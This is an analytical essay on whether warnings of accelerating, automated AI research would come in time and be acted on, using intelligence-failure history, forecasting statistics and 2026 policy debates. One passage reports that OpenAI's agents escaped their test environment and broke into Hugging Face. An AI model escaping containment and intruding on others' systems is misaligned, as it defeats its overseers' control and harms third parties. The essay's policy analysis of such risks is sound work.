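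In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was about to attack. By the usual account, the chief of staff, David Elazar, took them seriously and ordered costly preparations, but no attack came. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), notes that the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than in October. Elazar complained that after May he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, who had been right that spring, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

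*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes this story, citing minutes from government and general staff meetings. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that they called up reservists for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. It attributes the excitement to the arrival in Egypt in April of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft, which gave Egypt the air power it needed for war under the theory. If that is correct, the analysts' own condition for war had been met six months before the attack, yet they went back to calling war unlikely.

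Israeli intelligence also mishandled the last reports before the attack. Egypt massed its forces under cover of a military exercise, and Israeli analysts accepted the exercise as the explanation. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. On 4 October, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian presidential aide who spied for Israel, told his handler that the Egyptian army would turn the exercise into a surprise attack. The news agency JTA reports that a senior Mossad official phoned the service's chief late that night and later testified that the chief "was half asleep and did not understand" the message.

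By the next morning, Soviet advisers' families were leaving Egypt and Syria, but military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. Marwan's final warning came a few hours before the attack. The Israelis took it to mean that the attack would begin at 6 p.m., but it began at 2 p.m. The Agranat Commission found that the warning was too short for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and that the four-hour error caused further disruption, particularly along the canal.

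American analysts missed the war too. *Perception*, another of Heuer's chapters, quotes an official review which found that they had often compared each day's reports only with the previous day's. The reports changed little from one day to the next, and nobody put them all together.

The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi compared five surprise attacks. According to Heuer's summary, whenever a broad assumption about the enemy conflicted with specific reports of preparations, officials trusted the assumption and did not re-examine it as contrary reports piled up. Because all five cases were failures, they cannot show how often officials correctly reject a false report because of such an assumption. On the 1973 war, the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune argues that documents from the period disprove the commission's claim that the conception caused Israel's initial failure. Rigid belief in the conception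 is well documented, but it is still unclear how much of the disaster it explains.

### Why new facts leave old theories standing

Heuer explained such errors using laboratory psychology and the work of Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how governments misread each other. In one experiment, people briefly saw playing cards, including some red spades and black hearts. They identified these more slowly and less accurately than normal cards, even after they knew the pack contained altered cards. People need more evidence to recognise something unexpected than something expected.

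Analysts also fit new facts to the theory they already hold. Jervis found this tendency strongest when the information is ambiguous and the person is confident and has a stake in the established view. All three conditions apply to arguments about AI. Someone who believes that AI companies exaggerate can dismiss a figure for AI-written code as marketing, then a staff survey, then a warning to investors. Each dismissal may be reasonable, since companies gain from such claims. But a person who discounts every company statement equally can learn nothing from any of them, including those that would expose the company to lawsuits if they were false. Toner and colleagues concluded from private conversations that the heavy use of AI inside the companies was real and "not merely marketing hype".

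Analysts can especially easily fit gradual change into what they already believe. Heuer reproduces a series of drawings in which a man's face gradually turns into a woman's figure. People who start at the man's end go on seeing a man long after a newcomer would see a woman. People close to AI research may miss its automation in the same way. Once AI can do a task, people tend to reclassify it as routine and count only the remaining work as real research.

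Naming milestones in advance is a partial safeguard against this kind of misreading. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 which milestones would signal a rapid acceleration or change their minds, and 22 of the transcripts discuss some. One participant wanted to see an AI train a model with seven billion parameters almost unaided. Another wanted AI to propose a new method for the later stages of training and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A third named 10,000 lines of code without an error.

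A year later, Field (2026) reported in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that AI had passed some of the milestones. Models had matched the best human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system from the company Sakana had produced papers that passed peer review at workshops, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy had built an agent that repeatedly edits training code, runs it, and keeps or discards the change. It would be useful to ask the same 25 people whether their views have changed. Anyone who named a milestone in 2025 and now considers it unimportant may have learned something about that milestone, or may be judging each result separately and missing the cumulative change.

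Even people who change their minds usually change them too little. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African, after giving them an arbitrary number to start from. Those who started from 10 percent settled on 25, and those who started from 65 settled on 45. This bias, called anchoring, would make an observer's estimate of the pace of AI research lag behind the real pace. Suppose the pace starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 every three months, doubling to 2 in a year. An observer who also starts at 1 and moves only a third of the way towards each new figure will put the pace at 1.6 when it has reached 2.

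The last of Heuer's mechanisms is mirror-imaging, the assumption that other people will act as one would in their place. In 1977 American analysts saw what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many dismissed it because they saw no enemy on whom South Africa could usefully drop a bomb. A professor who would never let an AI agent run an important experiment may assume that a company wouldn't either. Assumptions about rivals can mislead too. One of Field's participants, a professor from China, said that Chinese AI companies mainly want to sell applications and do not think about an intelligence explosion. An American who assumed they were racing towards one would misread them, and so would anyone who relied on the professor's description after the companies had changed their plans.

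These mechanisms are better established in the laboratory than in intelligence offices. Heuer wrote in his preface that he had picked the experiments that seemed most relevant to analysts. Most participants in those experiments were not analysts and had no career or reputation at stake.

### The developers who thought they were faster

An experiment on software developers shows that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work. Between February and June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 39 percent longer.

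The developers misjudged their speed even though they had done every task themselves, possibly because the work felt easier and they mistook ease for speed. Their belief implied that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measurement implied about 0.84 times, so they overstated the effect by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated their fourfold gain by the same factor, the true figure would still be about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor for other people with much better tools, but an exaggerated report can still describe a large effect.

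The result soon posed the opposite danger, that sceptics would rely on it too heavily. METR had carefully measured the tools of early 2025, but on only one kind of work. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues still cited the slowdown as a reason for uncertainty about the gains from AI coding. In METR's follow-up, published the next month, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits the estimate was 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

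Both ranges in the follow-up include no effect, so a sceptic could still call it inconclusive, although the refusals that spoiled the trial probably hid some of the gain. By late 2026, the first trial is poor evidence about how much current models help, but it is still good evidence that developers misjudge their own speed.

### Company researchers and academics

People who work in different places also draw different conclusions about the same technology. Field and colleagues interviewed seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, but the academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Sixteen of the 25 expressed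 some doubt about explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively.

The two groups also talk about the subject differently. People at companies said they discussed it regularly, with their leaders' encouragement. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another academic said that anyone who brought up the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being taken for a crackpot.

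Participants offered Field three explanations for the gap. The first is that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. The second is that people inside the companies see models improve firsthand and watch objections fail. The third is that companies answer to investors, who reward large promises. The first and third would mean that insiders are too credulous, and the second that outsiders are too slow.

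These explanations make different predictions. If seeing the evidence changes minds, sceptics who gain access to a company should become less sceptical. This happened to METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic and then found it. If selection explains the gap, company researchers should have held their views before they were hired, which an interviewer could check against their earlier writing. The four former employees in the study had mixed views, but that is too few people to show anything.

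The sample may also be skewed, because the team invited 182 people and those who accepted may care more about the subject than those who declined. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, partly from a training programme for AI safety researchers. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are good evidence of what the two groups say about each other, but they cannot show how common each view is.

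### Theories that absorb the same data

Better data might not settle the disagreement. At the Georgetown workshop, Toner and colleagues found that people talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. The report describes four:

| Picture | What happens as AI takes over tasks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Gains compound, and each bottleneck soon gives way | Automation rises over several model generations, but research on fixed compute does not speed up |
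| Fizzle | Automation rises, but each gain leads to a smaller one | Each generation speeds up research by more than the last, on fixed compute |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks stay human and limit the pace | AI takes over the tasks that people had named as the limit |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new work that AI cannot yet do | Research goes just as well after people leave it |

The last column is an attempt to derive tests from the workshop's descriptions. Early on, under all four pictures, AI does more of the work and research goes somewhat faster, so METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is compatible with all of them.

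Both camps can also explain away evidence against their view. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer and predicted that the models would catch up suddenly once someone improved it. When AI automates another task, the fast camp expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The slow camp replies that AI has only automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and is now closer to the next obstacle.

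Both answers are plausible, but neither can be falsified without a date or a limit. Someone who believes in a lasting bottleneck would have to name the task AI can't do and say how long that will remain true, while someone who expects an explosion would have to say by when AI will do the task and how much faster research will then go. One of Field's participants came close to this in 2025. He assumed that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, and thought that five more doublings might bring it to 40 hours. Five doublings would take 20 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2027.

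A log of the new kinds of work researchers take on as AI absorbs their old work would be especially informative, as would a comparison of research projects with and without human direction. Toner and colleagues list the first among their indicators because a steady supply of new human tasks would support the "expanding pie" view. Field describes full automation as the phase in which results improve when people stop overseeing the work. If results get worse without oversight, people still contribute something, however much of the code AI writes.

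Some observations could separate the theories, but most would do so late. Researchers have to wait to see whether a bottleneck lasts, and they can tell an explosion from a fizzle only after several generations of models. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to generating ideas and setting strategy. The time between the earlier steps might help predict the last one. But they knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting strategy, so progress could slow down or speed up at those steps without anyone measuring it.

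### Seeing an onset that is not there

The same habits can also produce false alarms. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. Most agencies thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought for rockets were meant for enriching uranium. Analysts also took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden it well.

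Jervis studied the case and concluded that, given what Iraq had done before, it was reasonable to think it probably had such weapons. He found that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their judgement. Their main fault was failing to notice that their confidence came much more from the plausibility of the story than from new evidence.

An observer who is sure that the onset has come could take a company's announcement of faster research as confirmation, and its silence as a sign that it is hiding something. A committed sceptic makes the matching mistake, dismissing the announcement as hype and taking silence for a lack of progress. Both interpret the company's behaviour to fit what they already believe, so it doesn't help them judge whether the onset has come.

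People also see connections that are not there because they count only the striking cases. The psychologist Jan Smedslund gave nurses 100 cards, each describing a patient, and asked whether a symptom was related to a disease. In one version the two appeared together on 25 cards, and 18 of 19 nurses saw at least a weak relationship. There was none, because the disease was just as common among patients without the symptom.

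Suppose 25 of the 50 projects that used AI at a laboratory finished early, and so did 25 of the 50 that did not use it. These results don't show that AI sped up the work, but an analyst who looks only at the first group could conclude that it did. As AI spreads to almost every project, the second group disappears, and the laboratory collects more and more examples of fast work done with AI but has nothing to compare them with.

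Detailed stories can also mislead. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 forecast that Field and colleagues asked their participants about, describes month by month how AI research might become fully automated during 2027. Such scenarios help people think through an unfamiliar possibility, but they also make it feel more likely, even though each added step makes the whole story less likely. Similarly, the belief that the world would notice in time becomes less likely with each of the five premises it depends on.

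Analysts would be most tempted to report a false onset when ordinary causes produce a sharp change. Someone who saw only the sevenfold bend in OpenAI's loss curve could have announced the onset in November 2026, although the company may only have been catching up on neglected work. Companies and their shareholders could gain from such an announcement, and people who have warned of an onset for years would feel vindicated. If a government restricted research because of a false alarm, it would have less authority the next time, when the evidence might be better.

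### Why cures for one error cause the other

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. The man is said to have boasted that worried colleagues predicted war every year, that he denied it each time, and that he was wrong only twice. His forecasts were right about 96 percent of the time but useless for warning. Someone who denies every year that AI research has taken off can build up a similar record and still miss the year it does.

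Betts argues that no reform can eliminate intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, the people who judge it are torn between different dangers, and reforms decay once the memory of the disaster fades. He thought major failures owed more to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, than to analysts who overlook data. After the 1973 war, reformers proposed six changes to Israeli intelligence, such as a special adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Betts points out that the United States already had an equivalent of each, and American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

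The proposed cures also have side effects. Analysts who always assume the worst will miss fewer attacks, but they will raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening. An official devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the majority, may become a ritual that everyone can ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office scores 1,000 crises for danger, and 40 of them end in an attack. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the average before a real attack is 1.5 standard deviations higher than in the other crises. The office can choose how high a score must be before it issues a warning:

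| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless crisis | Attacks caught, out of 40 | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 35% |
| 1 | 28 | 152 | 16% |
| 0 | 37 | 480 | 7% |

With the lowest threshold, the office catches nearly every attack, but 13 of every 14 warnings are false. Leaders who learn this from experience will discount the true one too. Successful warnings do little to restore their trust. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that "a non-event attracts no attention", and if an enemy calls off an attack because the victim has prepared for it, the forecast looks wrong.

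Analysts who group a new warning about AI with earlier ones may expect it to pass as they did, even when it concerns something different. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the companies carried on. By August 2026, according to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The first two warnings were about misuse and general risk, so their outcomes are weak evidence about a claim that employees make about their own work.

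The usual reply to Betts is that analysts can learn to judge evidence better, which reduces both missed attacks and false alarms. In the example, if better analysis doubled the distance between the two averages, analysts using the strictest threshold would catch 34 attacks instead of 12, with the same 22 false alarms. Heuer designed his table of competing hypotheses to improve analysts' judgment by making them look for evidence against each explanation.

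Tests of the method have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced bias only among people without professional experience of analysis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a test on 50 British intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned the method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues who worked without the method. A similar study found that trained analysts skipped some steps.

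Simpler measures did better. When Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, the typical error fell by 61 percent. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015, less than an hour of training in probability made volunteers roughly 6 to 11 percent more accurate. These results come from questions with known answers, but people may disagree about whether the onset of automated AI research has happened even after it is over. *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of a later book by Betts, reports his advice that policymakers accept an occasional disaster as unavoidable.

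Averaging people's estimates would at least be easy to try on AI. Every three months, a dozen people from companies, universities and government could each write down the probability that research at the leading company had doubled in speed, before discussing it with the others. They would first have to agree on how to measure that speed. After two years, their written estimates would show who had changed their minds too slowly and who had raised the alarm too soon.

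## Whether a warning would come in time and be acted on

Two years of written estimates would help only if the acceleration left time to use them. This lead time runs from a usable warning to the point after which action no longer helps. The longer observers take to be sure that something has changed, the less lead time remains.

### How long an observer would have to wait

Suppose an index of AI capability rises 14 points a year, as Epoch AI's has since late 2024, and individual models typically score about 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace then doubles to 28 points a year, scores pull away from the old trend by 14 points a year. An observer who waits for a gap of 6 points, twice the usual scatter, would detect the change after 6/14 of a year, or about five months. If companies release models three months after they start using them, the observer would detect it after about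 eight months.

If the pace becomes ten times as fast instead, the gap grows by 126 points a year and reaches 6 points in 17 days. The release lag is still three months, so the warning comes after about three and a half months. For a pace m times the old one:

months until the warning = 12 × 6 / (14 × (m − 1)) + 3

A larger acceleration is easier to see, but the index also rises further before anyone notices. In the tenfold case, it rises about 42 points before the warning, nearly as much as it rose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

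Calculating a lead time also requires a deadline. Suppose, arbitrarily, that action stops helping once the index has risen 28 points, which is two years' progress at the old pace:

| New pace | Gap reaches 6 points | Warning arrives | Deadline passes | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.3 months | 13.3 months | 16 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 times | 5.1 months | 8.1 months | 12 months | 3.9 months |
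| 3 times | 2.6 months | 5.6 months | 8 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 times | 0.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | None |

None of the lead times reaches four months, and in the tenfold case the warning comes five weeks after the deadline, mainly because of the release lag. If companies published their internal scores immediately, the observer would have almost two months to act after a tenfold acceleration and almost seven after a doubling.

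The observer could also raise a false alarm. If scores follow a bell curve around the trend, with a standard deviation of 3 points, about one leading model in 44 will score at least 6 points above it by chance. With ten such models a year, a false alarm would occur in about one year in five. Waiting for a gap of 9 points would make false alarms rare, but it would leave less than six weeks of lead time after a doubling.

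A gradual change takes longer to detect than a sudden one. If the pace climbs steadily from normal to double over a year, the gap reaches 6 points only after 11 months, and the observer learns of it after 14.

The events of 2025 and 2026 roughly fit this calculation. METR dated Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025. Ten months later, Epoch AI's index still showed no recent speed-up, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. An observer waiting for a 6-point gap would have raised the alarm in November 2026, when Fable 5.2 scored 174 and the trend implied about 168. That was thirteen months after the acceleration, and even then a single high score could have been luck. METR had seen Anthropic's internal records, but it also published its finding in November 2026.

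### How long an acceleration might last

Whether a delay of eight or thirteen months matters depends on how long the acceleration lasts. In Chan and colleagues' central case, progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over all the research. If the index followed that curve, starting from 14 points a year, the gap would reach 6 points after about 11 months, and outsiders would see it after about 14 months. By then, progress would be nearly four times as fast as at the start and would reach ten times as fast about three months later.

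Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether automated research could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. In a 2025 follow-up, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that such an explosion would be about 60 percent likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent likely to compress more than ten years into the same period. An outsider using the 6-point rule would notice either scenario partway through, after about six months if progress ran at three times the old pace, or about four months at ten times.

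Slower accelerations would leave much more time to respond. In Burtsev's mild case, feedback shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to 13, so an observer who needed a year to notice would still have most of that time left.

Governments rarely make law in three months. California's SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction to the governor's signature, and another three to take effect. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, and gave companies even longer to comply with much of it. Governments can move faster in an emergency. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion rescue of the banks within two weeks of the Treasury's request, but by then Lehman Brothers had collapsed and the crisis was obvious.

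*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a thought experiment to show how faster change affects decisions. It compresses the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, but people think no faster than before. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The effect is the same as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

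The scenario covers technology as a whole, which would probably speed up later than AI research. The paper also accepts that very capable AI advisers could help leaders decide faster. It still argues for preparing early because some measures, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power, take a long time even with such advice.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar complaint about politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

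### What makes leaders act on a warning

Even when a warning comes in time, leaders often do little about it. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that American policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends took.

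Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former US naval intelligence officer, studied why some warnings work and others don't. Most earlier research had looked only at disasters, but his *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compared them with attacks that intelligence had helped to stop. Dahl found that general warnings, however accurate, rarely lead leaders to act. Leaders act when they have specific warning of an attack and are willing to listen to the people giving it.

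He contrasts two naval cases, Pearl Harbor and Midway. Before Midway, in the spring of 1942, American codebreakers worked out where Japan would attack, roughly when, and with what forces. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted his intelligence officers enough to move his few aircraft carriers into position without needing years of essays on Japanese strategy, and his fleet won the battle.

This is discouraging for strategic warning about AI, because specific evidence tends to arrive late. It also suggests that a forecast of dangerous acceleration "within a few years" will achieve little on its own.

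The first weeks of COVID-19 are a good test of Dahl's finding. Intelligence agencies and health experts had warned of a pandemic for years, but most governments had prepared poorly. The specific warnings began on 31 December 2019, when officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. On 20 January China confirmed that the disease spread between people, and three days later it locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

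The United States announced on 31 January 2020 that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. It then wasted most of February. The government's first Covid-19 test kits gave unreliable results, few laboratories could test anyone, and the president played down the danger in public. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Americans to expect the virus to spread and warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. The president declared a national emergency on 13 March. Such delays do serious harm when a danger grows exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, there are 64 times as many after three weeks.

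Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, before anyone had confirmed that COVID-19 was contagious. It had reorganised its emergency system after suffering badly from SARS, a related disease, in 2003.

The American case supports Dahl's theory, because by late January the warning was quite specific but officials weren't willing to act on it. Dahl later wrote a book on the pandemic, subtitled *Why Warning Was Not Enough*. Taiwan fits the theory less well, because its officials acted on a vague warning. Willingness seems to have mattered more than specificity in this comparison. But Taiwan also had plans and legal powers ready to use, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of willingness from that of preparation.

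### Whether AI has a fire alarm

People may hesitate even when each of them privately suspects danger. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Seventy-five percent of those who were alone reported it. When the other two people present were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent did. Among groups of three ordinary participants, somebody reported the smoke in 38 percent of groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, somebody would have done so in 98 percent of groups.

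*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, bases an argument about AI on this experiment. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is fairly weak evidence of a fire, weaker than smoke under a door. The alarm makes it acceptable to react, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody looks foolish for walking out.

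He expected no equivalent for AGI, and he expected experts to keep disagreeing until very late. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. So anyone waiting for a signal that made concern respectable would wait too long.

Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as he thought, since people in a group may also take others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. She also pointed out that societies have acted on slowly growing dangers without one decisive alarm. In her view, many smaller things can make a group less hesitant to act, such as a respected person speaking up or better evidence that everyone can discuss. She worried that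 people who accepted the fire-alarm argument might overlook these.

Yudkowsky's essay implies that a series of partial warnings should leave most people's views unchanged, whereas Grace's implies that each warning should shift some people's views a little and make the next one easier to act on. Events in the second half of 2026 provide some evidence about both predictions.

### The calls to slow down

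In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP counts more than 1,300 signatures. The letter's main claims are that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous and that the option to slow it down is worth building, but IFP finds no specific justification for them in the letter. The request could cover many policies. By Dahl's standard this was a general warning, though it came from people well placed to know.

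More warnings followed in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him.

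On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan. Companies would give evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

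It was now acceptable in the industry for a chief executive to ask for a slowdown. Much of the US government reacted differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

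*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system of official approval. Liability can deter recklessness, but it applies only after the harm, so it gives no one advance warning. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks had estimated that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and might lose that lead through overregulation. On that estimate, a slowdown prompted by a false alarm could also end the lead.

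The government's main response came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. The accord calls for four layers of checks, including outside reviews and independent supervision by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei described it as a start, while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that by late October lawmakers were treating the AI leaders as a political liability.

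On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was more specific and proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training runs or releases. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

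The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments but the makers of small custom models cannot. That would be a serious flaw in a law covering every model, but Amodei's outline is for frontier models, so a carefully drafted law could leave most small developers out. Safety advocates reply, as VandeHei and Allen note, that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone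 can download and alter them. A legislator who agreed would find it harder to spare small developers the costs Sacks described.

People who want more regulation distrust the companies too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked for a slowdown, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states. If a company publicly asks for rules but privately lobbies against them, leaders have good reason to ignore its warnings.

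Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. Both steps cost money, which makes them more convincing than essays, although a company far enough ahead can wait a few weeks without losing its lead.

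Grace's account fits these months better than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because partial warnings did produce partial action. Companies let in outside evaluators and delayed some work, and the US and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But nothing the US government adopted forced a company to slow down, and the officials who could have changed that mostly doubted the people giving the warnings. Eleven weeks is very little time to pass a law, though it is slightly longer than the tenfold acceleration in the worked example takes to reach its deadline.

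### Deciding in advance

If detection takes months and legislation takes longer, the time left to save is the time spent deciding. A trigger agreed in advance ties an observation to a response, so that nobody has to begin the argument once the evidence arrives. The main proposals differ in who makes the judgement and in how much a mistake would cost:

| Measure | Who decides that the line has been crossed | What follows | Cost of a false alarm |
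|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in a company's safety framework | The company | More safeguards, or a halt | Lost time and ground lost to rivals |
| Limit on pretraining loss | The company, unless outsiders hold the test | No further progress until it proves its safeguards | A halt for a model that is no more dangerous |
| Waiting period | Nobody, since every new model sets it off | A fixed delay before the model does research | The same delay, every time |
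| Comprehension audit | Independent auditors, subject to appeal | A pause for the work concerned | One project and its releases held up |
| "If-then" pacing | Undecided; a federal centre would draft guidelines | Chips and staff move to other uses | Slower research, but more products |
| Rehearsal | Nobody; the organisers write the scenario | Leaders practise their decisions | A few days of their time |

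#### Company thresholds

OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 sets a strict threshold for AI self-improvement. One test for the highest level is whether the company can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But if "several" means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before it reached the threshold. Its leaders would make the decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and the framework lets them adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

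Anthropic's threshold is lower, at twice the earlier pace. The company and METR differed over whether it had crossed that line. This points to another weakness, because a company that decides whether it has crossed its own threshold has a strong incentive to settle doubts in its own favour.

Thresholds can also miss the danger they are meant to detect. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a researcher's objection that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on automated research but don't say what values would lead to limits.

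#### Loss limits and waiting periods

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid much of the release lag, because a company can see a model's loss during training. Altman and Brockman want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence, and Pachocki's loss figures could define those thresholds. An outside body would have to measure the loss on text the companies had never seen, or the companies could adjust their results. The limit would still miss gains from reinforcement learning, and it could stop a harmless model whose loss had fallen because its developer cleaned the training data.

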